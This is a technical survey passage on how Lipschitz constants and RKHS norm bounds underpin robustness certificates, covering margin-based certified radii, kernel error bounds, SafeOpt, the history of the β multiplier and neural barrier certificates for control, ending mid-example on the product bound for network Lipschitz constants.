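# Lipschitz and RKHS smoothness assumptions in robustness certificates for learned functions

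## How a smoothness constant turns scores or samples into a guarantee

A robustness certificate is a computed statement that a function's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. For an image classifier, the statement may be that no change to a given picture below a certain size alters the predicted class. For a robot whose performance depends on a few controller settings, it may be that performance stays above a safe level at settings nobody has yet tried. Certificates for classifiers address a weakness that researchers found about a decade ago. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), recounts how two groups independently found that small, deliberately chosen perturbations, some invisible to people, could make a trained classifier err. Testing covers only the perturbations somebody has tried, and many proposed defences that withstood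 the attacks of the day failed against better ones.

Evaluating a function gives finitely many values, which on their own do not limit what the function does between them. If f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 1, then f(0.5) could be 1 or minus a million. Drawing conclusions about nearby inputs requires a limit on how the function varies. Many certificates take that limit from a single number, either a Lipschitz constant or a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). We call either number a "smoothness constant".

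### The Lipschitz constant and the margin certificate

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x',

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L · ‖x − x'‖.

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality, so a certificate can use an upper bound, though the guarantee will be looser. For a differentiable real-valued function on a convex domain, the constant is the supremum of the gradient's length (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). The sine function therefore has constant 1. The logistic sigmoid, which is common in neural networks, has constant 1/4, and Luo and colleagues correct earlier papers that gave it as 1.

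A global Lipschitz constant holds over the whole input space, while a local one holds only over a stated region. For example, the function x² has no global constant on the real line, because its slope grows without limit, but it has a local constant of 2 on the interval from −1 to 1.

If the Lipschitz constant L is known, a single observation bounds the function everywhere. Suppose f(x₀) = 5 and L = 2. Then the function's value lies between 4 and 6 at distance 0.5 from x₀, and between −1 and 11 at distance 3. The width of this interval grows in proportion to distance. With several observations, the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound apply at each point.

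A classifier needs one more step, because its output is a label and labels jump. Behind the label stands a vector of scores F(x), one score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest. What has to be Lipschitz is the score vector. Let y be the winning class at x, let j be any rival, and let M be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Now perturb the input by δ. The scores move by the vector v = F(x + δ) − F(x), whose Euclidean length is at most L‖δ‖. The lead of y over j changes by v_y − v_j, which is the inner product of v with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths) the lead shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. It started at M or more, so class y stays ahead as long as

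‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the perturbation lowers the predicted class's score and raises the competing class's score by equal amounts.

With a margin of 3 and L = 2, the radius is 3/(1.414 × 2), or about 1.06. With the same input and scores but L = 200, the radius is about 0.0106, a hundred times smaller. A large margin does not by itself mean a large radius, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged.

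The factor √2 in the formula applies to the Euclidean norm. In the general rule that Brau and colleagues give, the factor is 2 if one measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single coordinate, and 1 if one adds up the absolute changes. L must refer to the same norm as the perturbation. If the network's last layer is linear, with a row of weights w_i for each class i, one can also bound each pair of classes separately. The lead of y over j then shrinks by at most L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖ per unit of perturbation, where L_sub is a Lipschitz bound for everything before that layer. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

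A local constant also gives a certificate. If L holds only within distance r of the input, the certified radius is the smaller of r and M/(√2 · L), because L does not limit how fast the scores change beyond that distance. Suppose the network with the global constant 200 has a local constant of 4 within distance 0.5 of the input. Then M/(√2 · L) is 0.53, so the certified radius is 0.5, almost fifty times the radius obtained from the global constant.

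The radius guarantees that the prediction does not change, which Brau and colleagues stress is different from the prediction being right. If a classifier is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a stated size.

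### Kernels, the RKHS norm and two error bounds

The second smoothness constant comes from kernel methods, a family of techniques for reconstructing functions from samples. A kernel is a function k(x, x') that scores the similarity of two inputs. It must be symmetric, and for any finite list of inputs the matrix of their mutual scores must be positive semidefinite, which is the condition for the scores to behave as inner products. The most familiar example is the squared exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel,

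k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. This version has "unit variance", meaning k(x, x) = 1.

Fix one argument of the kernel at a point x₁ and the result, k(·, x₁), is an ordinary function of the other argument. For the squared exponential kernel it is a bump centred on x₁. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with the limits of such sums, make up the RKHS of the kernel. For a finite sum g = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ) the norm has a closed form,

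‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and for other members of the space it is the limit of such values. The word "reproducing" refers to the property that makes the construction useful: f(x) is the inner product of f with k(·, x), so a statement about lengths in the space becomes a statement about function values.

A function's norm grows as the function gets steeper. For the squared exponential kernel, the least-norm function that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another has squared norm 2/(1 − k), where k is the similarity of the two points. If the points are one length scale apart, the norm is about 2.25. If they are a tenth of a length scale apart, the function must make the same drop over a tenth of the distance, and the norm is about 20. The norm also grows with height, and a single bump of height 3 has norm 3.

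Suppose now that someone has sampled an unknown function f without noise at finitely many inputs, and that f lies in the RKHS. Among all members of the space that pass through the samples, exactly one has the smallest norm, provided the kernel is strictly positive definite, as the squared exponential is. This is the minimum-norm interpolant s, the natural guess at f. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, state the standard limit on its error, which with a norm bound B ≥ ‖f‖ put in place of the norm itself reads

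|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(B² − ‖s‖²).

The interpolant s is a weighted sum of the bumps centred on the sampled inputs, and it is the orthogonal projection of f onto the space those bumps span. The samples miss the remainder, f − s, and Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖f − s‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖s‖². By the reproducing property, the error at x is the inner product of f − s with k(·, x). Since f − s is orthogonal to the span, only the component of k(·, x) orthogonal to the span contributes. The length of that component is the power function, P(x). Cauchy–Schwarz then bounds the absolute error at x by P(x)√(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²).

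P(x) depends on the kernel and the sample locations, but not on the sampled values. It is zero at every sampled input. With the squared exponential kernel, it reaches about 0.2 at a distance of 0.2 length scales from a single isolated sample. The data and the kernel determine P, s and ‖s‖, but B has to come from another source.

Suppose P(x) = 0.2 and ‖s‖ = 3. With B = 5 the error is at most 0.2 × √(25 − 9) = 0.8, and with B = 10 it is at most 0.2 × √(100 − 9), about 1.91. With B = 2 the expression has no real value. B = 2 cannot be a correct bound on the function's norm, because every function through these samples has norm at least 3.

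Real measurements are noisy, and for these the usual tool is Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, with the kernel supplying the covariances. Conditioning on noisy observations yields, at each input, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x):

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y,  σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

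Here y lists the observed values, K holds the kernel scores among the sampled inputs, k(x) holds the scores between x and those inputs, and λ is the noise variance the user enters. When λ is zero, the mean equals the interpolant s and the standard deviation equals the power function P. *Kernel-based Approximation Methods for Generalized Interpolations* (2017) gives this identity. It is one case of a wide correspondence between probabilistic and non-probabilistic uses of kernels, which Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues cover in their monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025).

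It is tempting to read μ ± 2σ as a guarantee. That reading would be correct, one input at a time, if nature had drawn f from the Gaussian process. In the setting of most certificates f is fixed and unknown, and only the noise is random. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the bounds that hold in that case. They all have the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x), for all inputs and all sample sizes at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

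In one computable version, for λ no larger than 1,

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where R limits how heavy the tails of the noise can be. The second term pays for the noise, and a user who knows R can evaluate it. The first term is the norm bound again. If the noise term comes to 2 and σ(x) = 0.1, then B = 5 gives an interval of ±0.7 around the mean and B = 10 gives ±1.2.

Other assumptions about the noise change the second term but do not remove the first difficulty. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, assume that the noise never exceeds a known size and obtain bounds with no failure probability. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) treats the noise as a function with limited norm and derives a bound that is tight even for small samples. It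 still lists the need to know the correct value of the RKHS-norm bound as a common limitation of kernel-based learning.

### From a norm bound to a Lipschitz constant, and why not back

The two constants are relatives. Apply the reproducing property at two inputs and subtract: f(x) − f(x') is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − k(·, x'). Hence

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · d(x, x'), where d(x, x') = √( k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x') ).

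Between two inputs, a function in an RKHS changes by at most its RKHS norm times d, the distance between the inputs as the kernel measures it. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, calls this result folklore and proves it. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes the RKHS norm as "a kind of Lipschitz constant". However, the constant applies to d, while a robustness certificate is normally about ordinary distance.

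For the squared exponential kernel, a bound on a function's RKHS norm converts easily to a bound on its Lipschitz constant. With r = ‖x − x'‖, the squared kernel distance is 2 − 2exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). Since 1 − exp(−u) ≤ u, this is at most r²/ℓ², so d(x, x') ≤ r/ℓ. A function with norm at most B therefore has Lipschitz constant at most B/ℓ. If B = 5 and ℓ = 0.5, the constant is at most 10. The factor 1/ℓ cannot be improved in general: *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives it as the exact Lipschitz constant of the map that sends x to k(·, x). With this kernel, the norm bound also guarantees that |f(x)| ≤ B however far x is from any sample, which a Lipschitz constant alone does not.

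A bound on the RKHS norm gives an ordinary Lipschitz constant only for some kernels, so each kernel has to be checked. For the Wiener kernel k(x, x') = min(x, x') on the interval from 0 to 1, the kernel distance is √|x − x'|, which no finite L can keep below L|x − x'| as the points get closer. The squared norm in this RKHS is the integral of the squared slope, so a ramp that climbs by √h over an interval of width h has norm 1 for every h, but its slope, 1/√h, grows without limit as h shrinks. Reverdi and colleagues give this kernel as their example of one whose map is not Lipschitz. Fiedler's general theorem is consistent with this example, since it shows that a Lipschitz kernel guarantees only that its functions change by at most a multiple of the square root of the distance.

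A Lipschitz bound does not imply an RKHS norm bound, even for the squared exponential kernel. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) notes in its proofs that every function in this kernel's RKHS is infinitely differentiable. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1 but a kink at zero, so it lies outside the RKHS and no finite norm bound holds for it.

The problem also affects smooth functions. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) writes the squared norm as an integral over frequencies ξ, with the squared strength of each frequency weighted by exp(2π²ℓ²ξ²). Doubling the frequency and halving the amplitude of a long ripple with one cycle per length scale leaves its steepest slope unchanged but multiplies its norm by more than a trillion. So an engineer who knows only the most a quantity can change per unit of input knows almost nothing about B.

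For kernels of this sort, the norm bound is therefore the stronger assumption, and it gives a stronger guarantee. With only a Lipschitz constant, the uncertainty at a new input shrinks in proportion to its distance from the nearest sample. Wenzel and colleagues mention that, for a norm bound with the squared exponential kernel, the known results usually give error limits that fall exponentially as the samples become denser. This faster rate is a good reason to want B, but it doesn't help in finding it.

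### A network in hand and an unknown target function

So far f has stood for either a trained network whose weights are known or an unknown target function, such as the response of a physical system, that one can only sample. Safe Bayesian optimisation is an example of the second setting. It searches for the best input of an unknown function without ever trying one whose value falls below a safety threshold. The inequalities are the same in both settings, but the status of the smoothness constant is very different.

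A trained network's weights determine its Lipschitz constant. Computing the constant exactly is hard for all but small networks, but an upper bound can be derived mathematically, with no assumption about the world. The drawback is that this bound can be loose. Tsuzuku and colleagues order four quantities, each no larger than the next: the margin divided by a computed bound, the margin divided by the true global constant, the margin divided by the local constant, and the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. (The quotients here omit a factor of √2.) For a small network with ordinary training, they estimated the three gaps as factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. They used the steepest gradients they could find in place of the true constants, which somewhat overstates the first factor, but most of the lost radius still came from the gap between the global constant and its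 computed bound. A loose bound reduces the certified radius, but the certificate remains sound because no perturbation inside that radius changes the prediction.

When the target function is unknown, there are no weights from which to compute the constant. The samples give a lower bound on it, as ‖s‖ = 3 did above, but no upper bound. A value for L or B must therefore be assumed, and the certificate is sound only if that assumption is true. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues find that, at least for the RKHS norm, there is currently no practical way to derive this value from realistic prior knowledge.

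Kernel methods involve both settings, because the interpolant s is known once computed, while the robot's response f remains unknown. The norm of s follows from the closed formula, and with ‖s‖ = 3 and ℓ = 0.5 its Lipschitz constant is at most 6. This bound certifies only the fitted model s. A guarantee about the robot requires the norm of f.

Loose wording also tends to hide the difference between saying that a function is Lipschitz and saying that its Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The first claim is qualitative and often holds without any extra assumption. Brau and colleagues remark that being Lipschitz "is not a rare property", since every feed-forward network made of standard layers, except attention layers, has it. But being Lipschitz implies only that a correct prediction with margin 3 has some positive certified radius, which may be 1.06, 0.0106, or a billionth.

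Membership of the RKHS is a similar but more delicate assumption. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues call it rather mild as a qualitative assumption, because many kernels have an RKHS whose members come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded, closed region. Much of statistical learning theory needs no more than this, and the algorithms there never use the value of the norm. But an RKHS can contain close approximations to a function without containing the function itself, and a certificate fixes one particular kernel, including its length scale. The frequency formula shows how narrow the choice of kernel can be. A squared exponential bump of length scale 0.5 belongs to the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel when the kernel's length scale is below about 0.71. If the kernel's length scale is 1, the bump's norm is infinite and no value of B makes the error bound true.

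## The view that the constant can be stated from prior knowledge

Samples of an unknown function give no upper bound on its smoothness constant, so the most direct approach is for the user to state one in advance. Control engineers have long done this, and so do users of safe Bayesian optimisation.

The argument for stating the constant from prior knowledge is that every method needs some assumption, because samples alone don't constrain the function's value at any other input. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the search for safe inputs without any assumption about the function "clearly a hopeless task". A stated constant at least makes the assumption visible. The conditional theorem "If the slope never exceeds 2, this setting is safe" can be true whatever the slope turns out to be, and an engineer can see from it which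 fact about the machine to check.

Engineers can often check such facts. Suppose a tank holds 10 kilograms of water and a 2-kilowatt heater. Warming that much water by one degree takes about 42 kilojoules, so the heater cannot raise the temperature by more than about 0.048 degrees per second. This limit follows from conservation of energy and requires no temperature measurements. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, name physical knowledge of this sort and high-fidelity simulation as sources of a Lipschitz constant.

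The tank is a favourable example because its input is time and its output is a physical quantity. In controller tuning, the input is a controller setting and the output is a performance score, and no conservation law limits how fast the score changes with the setting. The constant therefore comes more often from a simulator, and it applies to the machine only as far as the simulator is accurate.

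### Lipschitz interpolation

The simplest method that uses a stated constant is Lipschitz interpolation. According to Fiedler and colleagues, Milanese and Novara explicitly introduced it in 2004 to system identification, which builds models of physical systems from measurements, although similar methods had appeared before. Calliess extended it to a wider class of functions in 2014, and control engineers know his version as "kinky inference".

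The user states two numbers, a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. The noise lowers the earlier bound from a single observation by E, so a measurement y at x implies

f(x') ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x').

where d(x, x') is the ordinary distance between the inputs. The upper limit is y + E + L · d(x, x'). Both limits are exact consequences of the two stated numbers, with no probability of failure.

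Suppose a measurement reads 5, the noise never exceeds 0.5, the safety threshold is 3 and the stated Lipschitz constant is 2. An input at distance d is guaranteed to be safe if 5 − 0.5 − 2d ≥ 3, which holds for d up to 0.75. The user can therefore measure next at distance 0.7. If that reading is 4.2, every input within (4.2 − 0.5 − 3)/2 = 0.35 of the new point is also safe, and the safe region extends to distance 1.05 from the first point. A search can repeat this step to expand the safe region from a single safe input.

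Suppose the true constant is 4. The first measurement then guarantees safety only within 1.5/4 = 0.375. At distance 0.7, where the user took the second measurement believing it was safe, the function could have been as low as 4.5 − 4 × 0.7 = 1.7. The same formula applies in both cases, and the user cannot tell them apart from the first measurement.

Fiedler and colleagues point out that the slope need not be constant, because any continuous, strictly increasing function of distance that starts at zero can replace L · d. They also note that the noise limit can differ between inputs, between times, and between upward and downward errors. A user who knows that a sensor is less accurate at high temperatures can therefore set a larger noise limit at those temperatures.

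### SafeOpt

Lipschitz interpolation uses no property of a function except its greatest slope. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, adds a Gaussian process model and with it the norm bound B. It performs safe Bayesian optimisation over a finite set of inputs, with h as the safety threshold. One application in the paper uses data on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in rats, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful.

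1. The user supplies a seed set of inputs already known to be safe. At these inputs the lower limit on f starts at h. Everywhere else the function may at first take any value.
2. Gaussian process regression on the measurements so far yields a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the algorithm forms the band μ(x) ± βσ(x). It keeps only the part of each interval that also lies inside all earlier bands, so the intervals never widen. Let a(x) be the lower end of what remains and b(x) the upper end.
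3. The safe set grows. An input x' joins it if some x already in the set satisfies a(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h.
4. Within the safe set, the algorithm picks out the inputs worth measuring. Some are possible maximisers, whose upper end b(x) is at least as high as the best lower end in the set. Others are possible expanders, for which b(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h at some x' still outside the set, so that a good result there could certify new ground.
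5. The algorithm measures whichever of these inputs has the widest interval, and returns to step 2.

Step 3 is the rule of Lipschitz interpolation with a(x) in place of y − E. Suppose the threshold is 3, L = 2 and β = 4, and some safe input x has μ(x) = 5 and σ(x) = 0.25. Then a(x) = 4, and the algorithm certifies everything within 0.5 of x. The upper end is 6, so the algorithm could certify at most everything within 1.5 of x, and x is a possible expander if any uncertified input lies that close. If further measurements reduce σ(x) to 0.1 and leave the mean at 5, a(x) rises to 4.6 and the certified distance to 0.8. Repeated measurement can therefore enlarge the certified region, which it cannot do in Lipschitz interpolation when only the noise limit E is known and every measurement gives the same reading.

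The norm bound B enters in step 2 through β, so it affects every later step. L enters in steps 3 and 4. In step 4, a wrong L at most wastes measurements, because all the candidates are already in the safe set. In step 3, the algorithm can admit an unsafe input if either constant is too small, because a small B may put a(x) above the true value and a small L makes the algorithm extrapolate too far even from a correct a(x).

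Sui and colleagues assume that f satisfies both smoothness bounds, that the noise is bounded with mean zero whatever came before, and that the seed inputs are safe. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every input the algorithm tries is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it can identify an input whose value is within ε of the best reachable value. The reachable set consists of the inputs that one could certify by repeating step 3 with f known to within ε. If an unsafe valley separates two safe regions, a search that starts in one never enters the other, even if the best input lies there. Stating a larger L than necessary shrinks the reachable set, which can exclude better inputs.

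For the squared exponential kernel, the norm bound B already implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, so stating L separately adds information only if L is smaller than that. Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that certifies an input when the lower end of its own interval is above h, and they note that this variant can drop L in practice. According to Fiedler and colleagues, a variant without L became particularly popular in robotics. Without L, B is the only smoothness constant on which safety depends.

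For the synthetic tests in the original experiments, Sui and colleagues estimated L from the gradients of random functions drawn from the Gaussian process. That was reasonable because the test functions came from the same process, but a user with a real machine has no such process to draw from.

### How the formula for β changed

The band in step 2 is valid only if β is large enough, and researchers have given several formulas for it. The history below follows Fiedler and colleagues, with all formulas written so that β multiplies σ(x) and B bounds the norm. (Sui and colleagues let B bound the squared norm and multiply σ(x) by √β.)

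Srinivas and co-workers gave the first bound of this kind in 2010, for bounded noise, and SafeOpt adopted it:

β = √( 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ) ).

Here t is the number of rounds and γ is the maximum information gain, the most that t measurements at the best-chosen inputs could reveal about the function under the Gaussian process model. Chowdhury and Gopalan improved the bound in 2017 and extended it to noise that is unbounded but has light tails, with R as the limit on the tails:

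β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

The factor of 300 is gone, but γ is still hard to compute because it requires finding the most informative set of inputs. Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis already contained a formula that avoids γ. It is the computable version given earlier, whose noise term contains ln det(I + K/λ). Half of that log-determinant is the information gain of the measured inputs, which is never more than γ, so the older result is both tighter and easier to compute. Machine-learning researchers seldom used it, and others have since rediscovered it.

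An example shows how much the formulas differ. Suppose the noise never exceeds 1, so that R = 1 is valid, and λ = 1, B = 5, δ = 0.01 and t = 100. Suppose also that γ is 10 and the information gain of the actual measurements is 6. The 2010 formula gives β ≈ 1,531, the 2017 formula gives about 10.6, and Abbasi-Yadkori's gives about 9.6. Where σ(x) = 0.1, the first formula gives an interval of ±153, and the other two give about ±1.

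The improvement also made B more important. Raising B from 5 to 50 moves β from 1,531 to 1,533 in the 2010 formula, but from 9.6 to 54.6 in Abbasi-Yadkori's. The noise term in the 2010 formula was so large that an error in B hardly mattered, though the bands were too wide to be useful. Now that the noise term is small, B accounts for about half of the width in this example when B is 5, and a safety guarantee depends on using a correct value.

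Implementers mostly avoided both problems by setting β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues know of no implementation before their own that set β any other way. Such a constant does not depend on B, and no theorem supports it for a fixed unknown function. This practice should not count against the prior-knowledge view, since a user who picks β = 2 out of habit has not stated any knowledge about the function.

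### Newer kernel bounds still start from B

Work published in 2026 has made the treatment of noise more general and the intervals tighter. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, start from the observation that the prediction μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights wᵢ that depend on x. Its error therefore splits exactly into two parts. One is the error that the same weights would produce with noise-free data, and the other is the weighted sum of the noise. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the noise-free part is at most

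B · √( σ(x)² − λ Σᵢ wᵢ² ),

which is never more than Bσ(x). The noise part no longer involves f, so one can bound it with whatever is known about the noise. Teutsch and colleagues do this for bounded noise, for light-tailed noise including correlated noise, for noise with somewhat heavier tails, and for noise about which the user knows only a limit on the variance. Weaker knowledge costs width. With light tails, the noise term grows with the square root of ln(1/δ) as the permitted failure probability δ falls, but with only a variance limit it grows with 1/√δ.

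Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, treat functions with several outputs. Their example is a drone whose horizontal and vertical accelerations depend on its tilt, with wind as the disturbance. They assume no probability distribution for the wind and require only that its force stay inside an ellipse that is wider in the horizontal direction. The best possible upper limit at a new input is the largest value the function could take there, given that its norm is at most B and that it reproduces the data when combined with some allowed disturbance. They show that one can compute this limit by minimising the familiar expression, mean plus multiplier times standard deviation, over a set of artificial noise levels. Any choice of these levels gives a valid limit, so a user who stops the minimisation early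 still has a sound certificate.

Both papers assume a known bound B on the RKHS norm. Teutsch and colleagues call this assumption common in the literature, and Lahr and colleagues call it standard. The optimal bound has no slack, so its width depends only on the data, the kernel, the noise limits and B. A better theorem of this type can give the tightest bound for a given B, but the value of B must still come from outside the theorem.

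### A control certificate with two Lipschitz constants

In certificates for control systems, the same inequality can contain one constant that can be computed and another that must be known beforehand. Many of these certificates use a barrier function V, which assigns a number to each state of the system and is positive for every unsafe state. If every state with V ≤ 0 leads at the next step to a state with V ≤ 0, a system that starts in this region never reaches an unsafe state. This condition is difficult to check because it must hold at infinitely many states.

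Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, train a neural network to serve as V and then check it at finitely many states. Write F(x) for the state that follows x when the controller is running. At each sampled state z they require a little more than the condition itself:

V(F(z)) ≤ (1 − α) V(z) − τ,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and τ is a safety reserve. Consider an unsampled state x whose nearest sample z lies within distance ε. The next states F(x) and F(z) differ by at most L_F · ε, so their values of V differ by at most L_V · L_F · ε. If V(z) = −c, then V(F(x)) is at most −(1 − α)c − τ + L_V · L_F · ε. That is no more than zero as long as

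ε ≤ (τ + (1 − α)c) / (L_V · L_F).

With τ = 0.1, α = 0.5, L_V = 2 and L_F = 1.5, every state at the edge of the region, where c = 0, must have a sample within about 0.033. Deeper inside, where c = 1, a distance of 0.2 is enough. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use this difference to reduce the number of samples.

The proof takes upper bounds on both constants as given. L_V belongs to a known network, so anyone with the weights can bound it. L_F belongs to the physical system together with its controller. If reliable equations of motion exist, one can derive a bound on L_F from them. Otherwise, the bound rests entirely on prior knowledge. If L_F is actually 3 but the user stated 1.5, the spacing at the edge is twice the allowed maximum, even if L_V is computed exactly.

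The assumption can also be a bound on the model's error instead of a value for L_F. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, treat the equations of motion as known and use only the Lipschitz constant of the certificate network. They bound this constant by multiplying the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector) and converting the result to the norm they need. Their certificate must fall by a minimum amount at every step until the system reaches its goal. If the real next state differs from the calculated one by at most ρ, which must be stated in advance, the certificate still falls as long as ρ is smaller than that minimum divided by the Lipschitz constant.

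Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, need neither a stated Lipschitz constant nor complete equations. They assume that the next state is a weighted sum of terms from a known list, such as powers or sines of the current state, with unknown weights. If the list contains every term in the real system, one sufficiently varied, noise-free run determines the weights exactly, and a formal solver can then check the barrier condition at all states. The guarantee therefore relies on the list of terms instead of the constant. They also mention related methods that tolerate missing terms if the user can state a bound on the size of those terms.

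These three certificates support the claim that a guarantee about unseen states always needs some outside knowledge, but they also show that the user has some choice about which knowledge to supply. Someone who cannot justify a value for L_F may be able to justify a model error or a list of terms.

### Why knowledge about a machine rarely yields a norm bound

The argument from engineering knowledge works far better for L than for B. Fiedler and colleagues base their negative finding about B on a review of how mathematicians have characterised the RKHS norm.

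Some results describe the norm through finite sets of points. For example, for every kernel, ‖f‖ is the supremum of the norms of the minimum-norm interpolants of f over all finite sets of inputs. But each finite set gives only a lower bound, and computing it requires exact values of f, which is unknown.

For continuous kernels on a bounded, closed region, Mercer's theorem gives a more concrete picture. It supplies a sequence of basic shapes eᵢ with weights λᵢ that shrink towards zero. If f is the sum of the shapes with coefficients cᵢ, then

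‖f‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ² / λᵢ.

The formula shows that the norm penalises any component along a shape with a small weight, which is also why an engineer cannot use it to set B. Suppose a function f has norm 5 and gains a component of size 0.001 along a previously unused shape whose weight is 10⁻¹⁰. The squared norm rises by 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹⁰ = 10,000, and the norm becomes about 100. B then has to be twenty times larger, even though few sensors would detect the change in f.

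The Fourier description, the integral over frequencies used earlier, applies to kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, and it has the same weakness. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, expanding the frequency weight as a power series turns the integral into a constant times

Σₙ (ℓ²/2)ⁿ / n! · ∫ |f⁽ⁿ⁾(x)|² dx,

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative. A limit on the slope controls one term of an infinite series. To reach a value for B by this route, the engineer would need limits on the derivatives of every order.

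For some kernels, a user can state the bound B from prior knowledge. With the Wiener kernel on the interval from 0 to 1, the squared norm is the integral of the squared slope, so a user who knows that the function is zero at the origin and that its slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude can state B = 2. The difficulty comes from very smooth kernels, not from the abstractness of RKHS norms. Practitioners choose these kernels in the hope of learning quickly from few samples, but stating B for them requires knowledge of fine detail that nobody has.

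Defenders of a stated B can answer that the bound is a modelling choice, like the noise level. Users of these methods already state E or R, and hardly anyone regards the guarantees as worthless. The comparison is partly fair, since no finite number of readings proves a maximum for the noise either. But a user can measure repeatedly at one safe input and see how much the readings vary, which is direct evidence about the noise. The corresponding evidence about B lies at inputs that the user has not yet tried and may not be allowed to try. Choosing a generous B does not help much either. Fiedler and colleagues observe that users have no way to judge what a generous value would be, and that an excessive one can stop the search from making any progress. They propose making safety depend only on L and a noise limit.

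A better defence is to report the assumption together with the result. In the interpolation example, an input at distance 0.5 from the reading of 5 is safe for every function whose Lipschitz constant is at most (5 − 0.5 − 3)/0.5 = 3. Similarly, for a norm bound B, if μ(x) = 5, σ(x) = 0.1 and the noise term is 2, the lower limit is at least 3 for every B up to 18. Both statements are correct, and neither requires the user to commit to a number beforehand. An engineer can compare a slope of 3 with what is known about the machine, but at present has nothing to compare a norm of 18 with.

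## The view that the constant can be computed from a network's weights

A user can calculate an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant from its weights instead of assuming one. The certificate then depends only on the mathematics and arithmetic being correct. But fast methods overestimate the constant, often enormously, and exact methods finish only for small networks.

### The product bound

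A feed-forward network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector of biases. An activation function such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z) then acts on each number separately. If one step stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, and the biases make no difference, because they shift both inputs by the same amount. ReLU and tanh have constant 1, so a network with K linear layers satisfies

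L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace this product bound to Szegedy and co-workers, whose 2013 paper was among the first to report adversarial perturbations. Scaman and Virmaux extend the bound to any function that a computer evaluates in differentiable steps. When the calculation adds the outputs of two branches, the bound adds their constants, so a block that computes x + g(x) has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g.

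The product also includes the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. Scaman and Virmaux use 1 for the sigmoid. Luo and colleagues correct this to 1/4, which makes the bound for a network with nine sigmoid layers 4⁹ = 262,144 times smaller. Software usually estimates the spectral norm ‖W‖ by the power method, which searches for the direction that W stretches most and returns the factor by which W stretches the best direction found. This estimate approaches ‖W‖ from below, so a strictly sound certificate has to add an allowance for the remaining error.

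A function with two neurons shows how loose the product can be. The absolute value is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

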